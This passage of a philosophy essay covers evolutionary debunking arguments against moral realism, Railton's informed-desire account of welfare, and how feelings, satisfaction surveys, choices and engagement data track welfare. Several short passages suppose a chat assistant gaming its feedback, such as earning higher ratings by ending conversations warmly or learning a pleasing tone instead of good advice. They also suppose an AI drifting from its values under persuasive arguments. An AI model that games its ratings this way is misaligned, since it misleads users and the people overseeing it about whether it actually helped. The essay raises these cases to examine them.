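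Street then asks moral realists how this influence relates to the attitude-independent moral truths they believe in. If there is no relation, selection has shaped our values without regard to those truths, and it would be astonishing luck if the two matched. The realist could instead say that selection favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths. Street replies with a simpler explanation, that judging that one should feed one's children gets children fed whether or not the judgement is true, much as a reflex pulls a hand off a hot surface. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, answers that the three main objections to the tracking account are flawed, but even realists such as Skarsaune tend to agree with Street on this point.

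Careful thinking might since have corrected the values we started with. Street replies that we can only assess some values by relying on others, which have the same origin. In *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, McKay (2023) compares us to a scientist whose assistants have given him inaccurate data. He can't correct the data by thinking harder about it. He might be able to if he had reliable knowledge from another source, but McKay argues that we have no such source in ethics.

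Richard Joyce's argument is about justification. As Sinclair reports it, Joyce asks us to imagine discovering that someone once slipped us a pill that causes the belief that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. The belief might be true, but we should stop relying on it until we find other evidence. Joyce thinks our capacity for moral judgement evolved because it made people cooperate. By contrast, our capacity to judge where boulders are presumably evolved at least partly because its judgements were accurate.

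The comparison with the pill is less damaging than it looks. Evolution may explain why we make moral judgements at all, but Sinclair's judgement about Jones also depends on the victim's agony, and nothing comparable connects the pill with Waterloo. In Joyce's revised version, the pill supplies only the *concept* of Napoleon, and random features of the surroundings then trigger particular beliefs about him. Whether the triggers of moral belief are random in this sense depends on what the moral facts are. If wrongness is the reduction of welfare, agony is a highly relevant trigger. Joyce recognises this, and argues separately that moral properties cannot be reduced to natural ones in this way.

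Copp answers the debunkers by holding that to be good just is to be conducive to social cooperation, according to the summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. On this view, if evolution inclined us to call things that promote cooperation good, it inclined us to call good things good. This is the substitution inference with cooperation in place of $N$. Street has a separate reply to naturalists who argue this way.

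Copp's reply requires only that selection tracked the moral facts roughly, and selection could not have tracked them more closely than that. It kept cooperative tendencies where they helped the people who had them, or those people's relatives, to leave descendants. Street thinks we also inherited a tendency to treat members of other groups worse than members of our own. If goodness is what helps people to cooperate in general, our evolved judgements should be fairly reliable about our own group and unreliable about other groups. The chat assistant's ratings have a similar gap, since they leave out people who never use it.

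### Assuming that survival or pleasure is good

A non-naturalist can't say that selection tracked goodness by tracking cooperation, since she thinks goodness and cooperation are different properties. But she can look for a third factor that connects our moral beliefs with the moral facts, just as two clocks can agree without affecting each other if the same clockmaker set both.

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, thinks the real difficulty is explaining why our beliefs about value correlate with independent facts about value. His explanation is evolutionary, with survival as the third factor that links the beliefs to the facts. *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?* quotes his assumption as "survival or reproductive success is at least somewhat good". Selection pushed our ancestors towards values that helped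 them survive. If survival is good, those values tend to favour good things, so our beliefs and the facts match without either having caused the other.

In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune uses pleasure instead. He assumes, as $P$, that pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it and pain is usually bad. Ancestors who enjoyed nutritious food, sex and their children's company pursued these things harder and left more descendants. We inherited the enjoyment and came to believe that what we enjoy is good. If $P$ is true, that belief is usually correct, because selection made certain things good by making them pleasant, whether or not they were good beforehand.

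Skarsaune does not claim to have shown that $P$ is true. If $P$ is false, he argues, then we are wrong to think that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin or that a happy day at the beach is better than a boring one at the office, and so many of our beliefs about value are false anyway. Realism is therefore no less plausible for implying that they are false. He accepts that selection may have misled us elsewhere but thinks that its influence there is weaker. For example, Christian ethics rejects repaying ill with ill, and most people he knows reject giving outsiders a lower moral status. These examples show that people can resist such tendencies, but they are little evidence that the influence is weak, because people who reject a prejudice in principle often keep acting on it.

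Street anticipates a reply based on pain. She asks whether a sensation counts as pain only if the creature is unreflectively inclined to get rid of it. If so, she says, the badness of pain depends on an attitude, which a realist can't accept. If not, we could have enjoyed pain. Skarsaune answers that realists meant only that value is independent of what people *judge* to be good or bad. A moral naturalist who cares about welfare needs this answer too, since how much something hurts depends on the person it hurts. Such a naturalist can accept that pain depends on the sufferer and still hold that its badness is independent of anyone's opinion of it.

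All these replies take some claim about value for granted, and debunkers object that this begs the question. As McKay puts it, a colour-blind man can't restore his confidence that a wall is green by looking at the wall again. Sinclair partly disagrees. He argues that a debunker who claims that moral beliefs are insensitive has the burden of proof, and that we may assume a moral truth to test whether her conclusion follows from her premises, but not to explain where moral beliefs came from.

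Sinclair seems right about this, but his defence is limited. It stops the debunker from proving that our moral beliefs are unreliable, but it gives people who already doubted those beliefs no reason to think them reliable. Philosophers descended from Street's lion-like ancestors would believe that a male should kill his rivals' cubs. They would reason that reproductive success is somewhat good, that killing the cubs promotes the killer's reproductive success, and that evolution has therefore steered them towards the good. If Enoch's assumption vindicates our values, it seems to vindicate theirs as well. Skarsaune's assumption handles this case better, because it implies that the cubs' pain counts against killing them.

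Assuming $P$ is also different from assuming that goodness is pleasure. For a non-naturalist, pleasure causes the belief that pleasure is good, but its goodness causes nothing, which leaves her in a position uncomfortably like the goblins'. If goodness *is* pleasure, as Sinhababu thinks, then goodness itself helps to cause the belief, and there is no third factor, because pleasure and goodness are the same thing. Neither assumption is enough to determine which acts are wrong, and Sinhababu's is larger than Skarsaune's, so people who doubt $P$ will doubt it even more.

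### Machines that learn from evolved values

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, ask what debunking arguments mean for people who have to choose values for AI systems. The conclusion of the most ambitious argument is that all our values are deeply mistaken and that we can't correct them. If it were sound, nobody could make even a reasonable guess about which values to give a machine. Telling the machine to follow the true moral theory would not solve the problem, because that decision also rests on a value judgement. Dale and Saad regard such sweeping arguments as the least plausible kind. But they point out that even a bad argument can matter, because an engineer whose evidence misleadingly suggests that her values are debunked should not simply build them in.

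Narrower arguments are harder to dismiss. Dale and Saad cite ones directed at retribution, selfishness and favouring our own species. They warn that if one of these arguments is right and developers ignore it or respond to it badly, the system may inherit the resulting errors in its makers' values. How much harm this does depends on the error. Slightly mistaken values might still lead to tolerable results, but a machine that accurately learned its makers' disregard for animals could do enormous damage, though perhaps no more than people who act on the same values.

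More feedback of the usual kind probably wouldn't remove such errors. Dale and Saad note that adults have received plenty of feedback from other people on all sorts of tasks, yet it would still be foolhardy to base a high-stakes decision on how an ordinary adult responds to a debunking argument. Training a machine to take these arguments seriously is also risky. It might learn to reject tribal loyalties and go on to reject the importance of friends and family. It might also come to doubt its own values because they came from humans, who often influence others in ways that have little to do with truth.

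Dale and Saad therefore recommend that AI systems err towards changing their values too little and that people remain able to correct them. A safe machine could become dangerous by responding badly to a debunking argument, and even a good response wouldn't make a dangerous machine safe. They also suggest giving power to a "parliament" of AI systems with very different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. This might stop one persuasive argument from causing a disaster, but it would help less against an error that all the members had learned from the same human data.

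Debunking arguments target people's moral verdicts, so they apply directly to a system that learns from those verdicts. The assistant in the four-step argument learns from users' reports of how much its advice helped. A woman who reports that her back still hurts isn't making a moral judgement, and her report can be accurate even if all her moral beliefs are evolutionary accidents. For this assistant, debunkers target step 1 instead, because the developer's conviction that reducing welfare is what makes acts wrong presumably has an evolutionary history too.

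That conviction may withstand evolutionary debunking better than most. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, whom Dale and Saad cite, argue that evolution undercuts selfish values but not impartial concern for everyone's good, roughly as one would expect if selection rewards looking after oneself and one's relatives. If they are right, a developer has some reason to count the welfare of people who never rate the assistant. But a non-naturalist can be just as impartial, so even if concern for welfare survives debunking, it isn't evidence that wrongness and the reduction of welfare are the same property.

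## How experience of welfare could correct what people want

Natural selection shapes what people value over many generations, but people also change what they want within one lifetime, often because getting what they wanted made them feel terrible. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, builds a theory of value around this kind of learning. His theory is probably the fullest naturalist account of how signs of welfare could bring someone closer to the moral facts.

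He thinks a realist about value has to show that the facts meet two conditions. The first is independence, which means that the facts don't depend on what we think, or even on what we have good reason to think. The second is feedback, which means that we interact with the facts in ways that shape what we perceive, think and do. A glass door meets both conditions for someone who is sure the doorway is empty, because the door is there anyway and they will bump into it if they try to walk through. The feedback condition is meant to answer Harman's challenge that moral facts seem to explain nothing about our moral beliefs.

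### What a better-informed self would want

Railton begins with what is good for a single person and leaves morality until later. People's wants often reflect ignorance or confusion, so he doesn't identify a person's good with what the person wants. Instead, he imagines a person, A, and an idealized version of him, A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and never makes mistakes about how to achieve his ends. Railton then asks what A+ would want himself to want if he were about to be in A's position. The answer can differ from what A+ wants for himself. For example, A+ has no use for more information because he already has all of it, but he might well want A to look for some.

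Something is good for A if it would satisfy one of A's *objective interests*, the interests that this advice reveals. Roughly, a person's good is "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing". This is a desire theory of welfare with a correction for ignorance. It handles Parfit's drug fairly well, because an adviser who foresaw a lifetime of pointless cravings would presumably not want you to start taking it. Railton also accepts the theory's unattractive implication that cruel or repulsive things might really be good for someone, given how that person is constituted. He would rather call such things morally bad than insist they could never be part of anyone's good.

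### Lonnie and the wrong drink

Railton's main example is Lonnie, who is travelling abroad and feels miserable. He is homesick, his stomach is upset, and he craves a glass of milk. He is also dehydrated, which he can't tell from how he feels. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed self, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

Lonnie drinks the milk and soon feels much worse. Still longing for something familiar, he notices a 7-Up sign in a shop window and drinks two lukewarm bottles. Within a few hours his mood improves. He drinks a few more bottles that night and wakes up feeling much better. The next time he is ill abroad, he is somewhat inclined, perhaps out of superstition, to look for 7-Up. If he can't find any, he might try a local lime soda or the mineral water he used to scorn. After several such trips, he wants clear liquids when he feels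 this way and has lost his taste for milk.

Feeling better is the signal that Lonnie has met his objective interest in rehydrating. His desire changes, but he need not learn that he was dehydrated or form any belief about his interests.

Another traveller, Tad, has the same illness but wants clear liquids from the start. Tad perks up while Lonnie stays listless. Railton's explanation is that Tad's wants fitted his interests better. The two men's beliefs about their interests couldn't explain the difference, because Lonnie might have been completely convinced that he needed milk.

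A sceptic could answer that water explains Tad's recovery and that the word "interest" adds nothing. Railton compares interests with chemical valence, which determines how atoms combine. Valence is still real and useful to chemists even though physicists can explain it by the structure of atoms. This seems right, but chemists have used valence to explain an enormous range of compounds, and Railton offers only the beginnings of a comparable theory of interests.

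His argument that people really learn this way is quite general. Human beings act mostly on wants rather than instincts, so they would not have lasted long if meeting their basic needs felt no better than neglecting them. He also predicts from the theory that people should usually judge their own interests better than outsiders do, get better at it with experience, and agree most about what is desirable in the areas of life where they are most alike. He notes that these predictions fit common opinion but doesn't claim to know that they are correct.

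### When feeling better misleads

Lonnie could not tell from his first recovery which feature of 7-Up had helped him. The drink is clear, but it is also sweet, fizzy, familiar and sold under a green-and-red sign, and his recovery was equally good evidence for each of these. He could separate them only by trying other drinks on later trips. Similarly, the assistant that learned a calm tone instead of good advice had evidence that fit both.

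Stomach upsets also tend to pass on their own. If Lonnie had spent the night holding a lucky charm, he might have woken up feeling better, credited the charm and taken it on his next trip. A lone traveller has no control group to check his results against, as Luettgau and colleagues did.

Delay causes more trouble. In the story, the milk makes Lonnie worse almost at once. Suppose instead that it comforts him for an hour and makes him ill overnight. With invented scores for how he feels:

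| Drink | First hour | Overnight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | +2 | −5 | −3 |
| 7-Up | +1 | +3 | +4 |

If Lonnie connects a drink only with how he feels in the hour after drinking it, he will learn to want milk. More trips won't help, since each one will strengthen that preference. Railton accepts that the mechanism becomes less reliable as an interest's effects on feeling become less direct. Some harms may never produce an experience that the person could learn from, and Railton thinks people quite often live out a normal life without recognising some of their most fundamental interests.

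It is especially hard to learn from experience that a pleasant thing is harmful, because the pleasure strengthens the desire for it. Railton mentions sugar, whose consumption was still rising when he wrote, even in societies that recognised it as a health hazard. He points out that human motives mostly evolved in conditions very unlike the present. Other people's experience can make up for some of what an individual misses, as when a doctor warns against a habit whose effects take thirty years to appear. But Railton adds that a culture can teach people to want things that are bad for them.

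### Discontent as a moral signal

The discussion so far is about welfare, not right and wrong. Railton defines moral rightness as what would be rational from a fully and vividly informed point of view that counted the interests of everyone affected equally. Practices are more or less right depending on how closely they approximate this standard, so on his account there is no obvious point at which wrongness begins. Step 1 of the four-step argument would need such a point.

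The account does suggest a way to compare one person's welfare with another's, which star ratings from strangers can't do. In the case of the cousins, the trustee would ask which would matter more to her: living in the flat if she were Ana, or keeping her share from losing value if she were Ben. Railton assumes that fully informed people would give fairly similar answers to such questions, which he admits is a rather strong assumption.

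Railton argues that a fact about what *ought* to be the case can help explain what happens. His example is a roof that collapses under snow because the rafters ought to have been thicker. The "ought" refers to a standard that a roof must meet to bear the load, and snow brings down roofs that fall short of it. He thinks societies that fall short of the impartial standard also come under strain, though much less predictably.

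Suppose a mining town's customs give no weight to the miners' injuries, and everyone there, including the miners, believes these customs are just. The miners still get hurt. They may lose heart, work badly and stop respecting the managers well before anyone calls the town unjust, and this discontent may help explain why people eventually do. If the miners can organise, they will press the town to take their injuries into account. In this social version, discontent signals that a practice discounts somebody's interests, and the town's norms change in response. Railton's historical examples include rebellions against feudal estates and movements for religious freedom, the vote, civil rights and collective bargaining.

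He also describes, with some "trepidation", three broad historical patterns that fit the theory. People have extended moral concern from the tribe towards the whole species. They have come to connect morality more closely with human interests, and less with divine commands or codes of honour. And they have come closest to impartial rules on matters such as aggression, theft and promises, where nearly everyone can harm nearly everyone else. Slavery and caste have been much harder to end.

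The third pattern is the most useful evidence because it predicts where impartial norms should appear, not just an overall trend. But the pattern also fits a more cynical theory. Self-interested people who could all hurt one another would agree to ban aggression and theft even if they didn't care about impartiality, and they would see little reason to free people who couldn't hurt them.

Railton says that evidence this general can't distinguish his theory from close rivals, such as one that gives weight to how benefits are distributed or one that equates a person's good with pleasure. The trustee therefore couldn't use such evidence to choose between options X and Y.

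The social mechanism fails most obviously when a group is weak. Its members may be scattered or severely repressed, or they may have learned not to want what they are denied. New World plantation slavery, for example, lasted for hundreds of years. Railton infers only that, in favourable conditions, there may be an uneven long-term trend towards including groups that can mobilise to some degree, and that in other conditions the trend may be in the opposite direction.

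People also become discontented when they lose unfair advantages. Slaveholders in the American South were discontented enough to secede. Railton recognises that the pressures can push in several directions and that groups often rebel to defend customary entitlements. So we can't tell from unrest alone which direction would be a moral improvement. We would also need to know whether the angry group's interests had been getting too little weight or too much, which is close to what the unrest was supposed to reveal.

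Children and future generations can't mobilise. Railton replies that other people can come to treat these groups' interests as their own, just as we look after our future selves, who can't complain to us either. This works tolerably well for children with loving parents, but much less well for people who will be born in three hundred years. He doesn't mention animals here, and he describes his moral point of view as impartial but human. Campaigners protest on behalf of animals, but their protests depend on what they happen to notice and care about, which may have little to do with where animals suffer most.

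This limitation matters for a test that Railton proposes. He says we have grounds to question a moral intuition if no mechanism that favours impartial outcomes helps to explain why we have it. The test works like a debunking argument but doesn't discredit every intuition. It may wrongly cast doubt on concern for animals, though, which could lack such an explanation simply because animals can't organise.

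### Whether anyone could be fully informed

The most persistent objections concern A+. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) argues that the approach is unworkable. To advise someone about how to live, A+ must compare very different lives, and it may be possible to know some of what matters about a life only by living it.

Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, which outlines Sobel's argument, distinguishes two ways in which A+ might do this. He could live the lives one after another and remember them all. But if he has already been a soldier, he can't experience a convent as a novice who has never known anything else. Or he could forget each life before he starts the next. He would then judge each life from inside it, but when his memories return, his judgements may conflict, with no obvious way to decide which to trust. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's related worry that the limitations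 we remove when we imagine A+ are part of what enables us to value things as we do.

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) doubts that A+ would have any authority over A. According to Norlin's (1995) review, she argues that what is good for a person must connect with what the person cares about. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, reports that Rosati also complains that full information accounts identify people with their current motives and so can't properly address the question of what kind of person to be. For example, if a timid man admires courage, an adviser who took his timidity as fixed might still want him to stay at home. Beaulieu replies that the man's ideal of courage is one of his motives too. That seems right about ideals he already has, but it doesn't help with ideals he would adopt only after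 becoming a different sort of person.

Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, grants the appeal of connecting a person's good with her own motivations, since it is otherwise hard to see why she should care about it. His doubts, as Gwern summarises them, are more practical. Becoming fully informed might take many lifetimes, and the adviser's judgements might keep changing as more information came in. Limiting the information to the science of her own day would avoid this, but her good would then depend on how much people happened to know while she was alive.

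Gwern answers that these arguments are much weaker if A+ doesn't have to be infallible. People compare lives all the time without being exactly right. This reply is convincing for Lonnie, who needs only one fact about milk. It is less convincing for the student who asked the assistant whether to abandon her degree, because staying and leaving might give her different tastes and ambitions, and she might later be glad of whichever choice she made.

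Railton's deeper reply is that the facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances, rather than Lonnie-Plus's recommendation, make clear fluids good for him. Those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. Railton compares Lonnie-Plus to an ideally informed physicist who judges that the probability of a certain rate of decay in a sample of uranium is one in five. The physical facts explain her judgement, and her judgement has no effect on the uranium. If such a physicist turned out to be impossible, the uranium would decay just as before. Likewise, Lonnie would still need water even if nobody could be Lonnie-Plus.

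This order of explanation also helps with a puzzle that Enoch raised in 2005, in a passage that a reader quoted in a comment on Gwern's outline. It makes sense to keep a watch's battery charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and charging the battery would be no improvement. Theories on which informed desires make things good must therefore explain why the desires need to be informed. Railton can say that information makes Lonnie's desires a better guide to what is good for him, just as a charged battery makes a watch a better guide to the time.

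But Railton uses Lonnie-Plus to pick out which facts constitute Lonnie's good. Water would relieve Lonnie's dehydration and milk would satisfy his craving, and Railton asks which of these facts Lonnie-Plus would act on. If Lonnie-Plus is impossible, all the facts about Lonnie remain, but we need another way to say which of them matter. Nobody worries about this in Lonnie's case, because everyone already agrees that feeling ill is bad for him. There is no such agreement about whether the student is better off with knowledge or with relief. Railton allows that several options may be equally good for a person, and perhaps hers are, but calling them equally good still presupposes a standard for comparing them.

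### Railton on moral learning and machines

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) asks how machines could reliably detect and respond to ethically relevant features of a situation, such as harm or bad intentions. He suggests that developers should perhaps not program in ethical principles or design machines to align with the preferences of the people they meet, because children don't become ethical in either way.

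According to research Railton cites, infants constantly predict what will happen, pay attention when their predictions are wrong, and gradually learn about other people's goals and beliefs. By their second year, many will help a stranger finish a task without encouragement or promise of reward. At three or four, they question an adult's rule if they think it is unfair or harmful. Railton thinks machines might learn in a similar way, by predicting what people will do over longer and longer periods and by working alongside them. They would start out curious and disposed to trust and cooperate, though experience could teach them to trust some people less. He says he has no expertise in how engineers would do this. In the 2022 Uehiro Lectures at Oxford, he asked again whether learning methods that had succeeded with games, images and language might also succeed in identifying moral issues. Kiener,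 in *Peter Railton's Uehiro Lectures 2022*, stresses that Railton's main concern in the lectures was the partially intelligent systems already in use, not a future superintelligence.

Such a machine would not need feelings. Railton thinks it could model people's inner states from their behaviour and give their goals weight for their own sake. Lonnie learned from feeling better, whereas the machine would learn when people did something it hadn't predicted.

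Accurate predictions can't by themselves make a machine care about anyone, as the example of the skilled torturer shows. Railton relies partly on the machine's initial disposition to cooperate and partly on the advantages of cooperation, since communities that share what they learn should come to know more than communities of exploiters. He cites evidence that psychopaths tend to be poor at controlling impulses and foreseeing bad outcomes. But he accepts that Machiavellian people can be intelligent and do well by exploiting a community that others sustain. A capable machine might do the same.

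People may also learn about more than welfare from social life. Railton polled his students about two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless you act. In one version, you wave the five off the track, knowing that a bystander will also see the gesture, step onto the track and die. Some 70 to 90% of the students said you should wave. In the other, you beckon a large man onto the track so that his body stops the trolley, and 60 to 70% said you should not. One person dies and five live in both cases, but most students said they would trust a roommate less for beckoning, and most did not say so about waving. Railton suggests that they were judging what kind of person would do each act. He calls these classroom polls only suggestive. Perhaps, too, trustworthiness matters because untrustworthy people reduce welfare in the long run. Still, a machine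 that learned ethics from people like these students would learn to respond to character as well as to the number of deaths.

A machine would also need to learn which of people's goals to serve. If it considered only what Lonnie was trying to get, it would bring him milk. Railton's doubts about aligning machines with preferences fit well with his earlier theory, on which a machine that cared about Lonnie would attend to his interests and offer him water. To do that, it would need evidence of how he felt the next morning as well as how gratefully he took the glass.

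## How closely measurable signals follow welfare

To serve Lonnie's interests, a machine would need a signal that rises when he is better off and falls when he is worse off. Step 2 of the four-step argument assumes that one exists. Researchers and companies mostly use four kinds of evidence: what people say they are feeling now, how satisfied they say they are with their lives, what they choose, and what they approve of or spend time on. How good each kind is depends partly on which theory of welfare is true.

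| Signal | If welfare is pleasure | If welfare is getting what you want | If welfare is a list of goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of present feeling | Close to direct evidence | Weak, since a desire can come true without your noticing | Covers enjoyment but not, say, knowledge |
| Life satisfaction | Fair, if people remember their feelings well | Good, if people judge their lives by what they want | Good only if people judge their lives by the right goods |
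| Choices | Good, if people predict their feelings well | Good, if people know what they are choosing | Good only if people want what is on the list |
| Approval and engagement | Shows a reaction, which may be pleasure or anger | Shows what someone wants at the moment | Shows very little |

A list theorist might do better to measure the goods themselves, for example by testing what people know or asking how often they see their friends.

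### Feelings and the memory of them

A hedonist would ideally record how someone feels at every moment and add up the results. It is easier to ask people afterwards how an experience was, but their answers depend on memory.

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, showed that memory can mislead. They had 32 male students hold one hand in painfully cold water (14 °C) for 60 seconds. In a longer trial, the students held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by about a degree. On a dial from 0 to 14, average discomfort after a minute was about 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one. It fell by 2.65 points during the extra half minute, so the slightly warmer water still hurt, but less.

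The long trial contained all the pain of the short one, plus more. Yet when the researchers asked the students which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one. In a replication without the dial, 24 of 37 did. Ignorance of the trials' lengths doesn't explain this very well, because on average the students correctly judged which was longer, but they gave duration little weight.

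Kahneman and colleagues think people judge an unpleasant episode roughly by averaging its worst moment and its last. In an earlier experiment, people compared strings of discomfort ratings, with each number standing for another five minutes. The ratings 2, 5, 8 add up to 15, and 2, 5, 8, 4 add up to 19, so the second episode contains more discomfort. But the average of the worst and last ratings is 8 for the first episode and 6 for the second, and people judged the second much less unpleasant.

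Asking an observer doesn't seem to solve the problem. In a study of colonoscopies that lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, duration had no significant effect on how bad patients later thought the procedure was. The doctors and nurses who were present also ignored duration.

Kahneman and colleagues call the students' choice a mistake. They doubt that anyone whose hand had been in the water for a minute would choose another 30 seconds over a dry towel. The choice might be defensible if a good ending were valuable in itself, which is plausible for a whole life but hard to believe about a minute and a half of cold water.

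Users of the chat assistant also rate a conversation once it is over. If the same pattern holds there, the assistant could raise its ratings by ending warmly, even when most of the conversation was frustrating and wasted their time.

### Satisfaction with too little

Life satisfaction questions ask people to judge their lives as a whole. A desire theorist has reason to like them, because a respondent presumably compares her life with what she wants from it. But what she wants may depend on what she thinks she can get.

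Jon Elster compares what philosophers call adaptive preferences to the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Amartya Sen argued that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to want little and take pleasure in small mercies, because constant disappointment would be hard to live with. Martha Nussbaum describes women in rural India who were badly nourished and had no reliable clean water, but apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation differently.

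What such cases show depends on the theory of welfare. A hedonist can say that a contented woman is better off than a resentful one, but hunger and illness hurt, so reports of her feelings during the day might reveal suffering that her satisfaction hides. On a simple desire theory, she lacks nothing because she has what she wants. Sen and Nussbaum fault these theories of welfare as well as the surveys. They would ask what people are able to do and be, for example whether they can stay healthy or get an education. Railton's theory can easily count clean water as good for the woman, because an adviser who knew what dirty water does would want her to want clean water. It is harder for the theory to count education as good for her if deprivation has left her with no wish that education would serve.

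Adjusting to circumstances is often sensible. A runner with bad knees who comes to love gardening has not deceived himself. Elster suggests distinguishing sensible adjustment from self-deception by whether a preference lasts when the person's options change. The fox would probably want the grapes again if he could reach them, whereas someone who has tried two ways of life and learned which he prefers will tend to keep that preference. To apply this test, a researcher has to change people's options and see whether their preferences change too. Surveys of people whose circumstances stay the same can't show this, and a charity that relied on them might send the least help to people who had given up hoping for any.

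### Choices as evidence

Economists often measure welfare by what people choose or how much they would pay. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) deny that welfare consists in satisfying preferences. Preferences are not always self-interested, as when a father sits up all night with a sick child, and people with false beliefs can prefer what is worse for them, as Lonnie did.

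In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, Hausman argues that preferences can still be *evidence* of welfare, whichever theory of welfare is true, provided that people are choosing for their own benefit, are well informed and are competent judges of what is good for them. Similarly, a good mechanic's opinion is evidence of a car's condition but doesn't determine it. Hersch explains in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* that this could allow policy-makers to use preferences without taking sides between philosophical theories.

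But someone has to show that the conditions hold. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, objects that more work is needed to show that even self-interested preferences are reliable enough. The cold-water study supports him, because the students were still poor judges even though they were choosing for themselves and, having just experienced both trials, were better informed than most people are when they choose. Kahneman and colleagues add that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to have a nicer memory of a procedure, but patients who had tried it with and without the extra pain would generally choose the longer version again. They leave open which of these preferences a doctor should respect.

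In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) directly compared people's choices with their reports of well-being. They paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections, and measured both how the users felt and how much money they would accept to stay off the site. An economist would usually infer that someone who demands payment to give up Facebook is worse off without it. But random assignment to deactivation increased people's reported well-being. It also lowered the value they put on Facebook afterwards, and the researchers suggest that traditional measures may exaggerate how much users benefit from it.

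People may have overestimated how much they would miss Facebook and learned during a month away that they were wrong. In Hausman's terms, they would then be better informed. Or the break may have weakened a habit and changed what they wanted without their learning anything. Their valuations would fall in either case.

Both signals might also be accurate, but about different things. People who deactivated Facebook spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarised. A hedonist would look mainly at how they felt, while a list theorist would have to weigh the friendships against the lost knowledge, and might think that someone who accepted feeling a little worse to stay informed had chosen well. The price a person demands also depends on how much money she has, since $100 matters more to someone behind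 on the rent.

A much larger experiment found small effects. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US presidential election. They paid a randomly chosen 27% to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the rest for one week. Participants then reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The longer break from Facebook improved an index of these answers by 0.060 standard deviations. The longer break from Instagram improved it by 0.041, which was not statistically significant after adjusting for the many outcomes tested. By comparison, the average psychological intervention in a review they cite improved people's emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations.

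We can't infer much from these figures about the most devoted users, because the experiment included only people willing to leave the platform for $25 a week. Answers to the question about the past four weeks also depend on memory, as did the students' judgment of the cold water.

The same survey shows how hard it is to compare different people's answers. After the researchers controlled for other demographic differences, Republicans scored 0.48 standard deviations higher on the index than Democrats, a gap eight times the effect of leaving Facebook. Republicans may have felt that much better, or members of the two parties may describe similar feelings differently. The experiment largely avoids this problem because random assignment puts about the same proportion of people who tend to give cheerful answers in each group. A company that simply compared its users' scores would still have the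 problem.

### What holds attention and what people say they want

Social media companies can collect a signal even more easily, by recording what users reply to, share or linger over. They rank posts by how much of this engagement they expect. This treats a reaction as a choice to see more of the same, but a user who replies in anger may not want more posts like the one that provoked it.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested Twitter's ranking algorithm in February 2023. They recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users went through both sets in random order and said what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets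 like it.

The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the latest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and made readers angrier, by 0.27. Readers also felt sadder, more anxious and happier, with happiness rising by 0.12. The researchers had expected happiness to rise and the other three emotions to fall. Readers said they wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the latest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. They clearly preferred the latest ones only for political tweets, by 0.18. So engagement was a poor guide to what people said they wanted from political content, but it did not run against their stated preferences overall.

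Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's tweets by what the user said they wanted. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. This matters for step 1 of the argument, which is about everybody's welfare, because the people under attack had no say in the ranking. However, the study had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, and the algorithm had picked half of them for engagement, so a platform that ranked all available tweets by users' stated wishes might do better.

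Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, compared the same platform's ranking with what users care about in general. According to Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), they surveyed 715 users about 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism, and scored the posts in their feeds on the same values. The algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. The proposed explanation is that people engage more with what they disagree with.

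That result is stronger evidence that engagement is a poor measure of what people value than that it is a poor measure of welfare. Someone who values tradition may be better off for reading a good argument against it, and may also enjoy reading it. An experiment on the social network Bluesky, which Northwestern (2026) describes, comes closer to measuring welfare because it also considered how people experienced the platform. Its findings suggest that a fairly simple change to the ranking can reduce exposure to toxic political posts, which attract a lot of engagement, without making the experience worse.

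### A perfect record of pleasure

A device that recorded everyone's pleasure and pain at every moment, in units that meant the same for everyone, would eliminate errors of memory and scale. Nozick's experience machine suggests that even this device might fail to measure welfare. Suppose a woman floats in the machine's tank, with electrodes on her brain, while it seems to her that she is writing a great novel and making a friend. The device would give the same readings for her as for someone who had really done both. A life-satisfaction survey wouldn't distinguish them either, since she would sincerely report that her life was going wonderfully.

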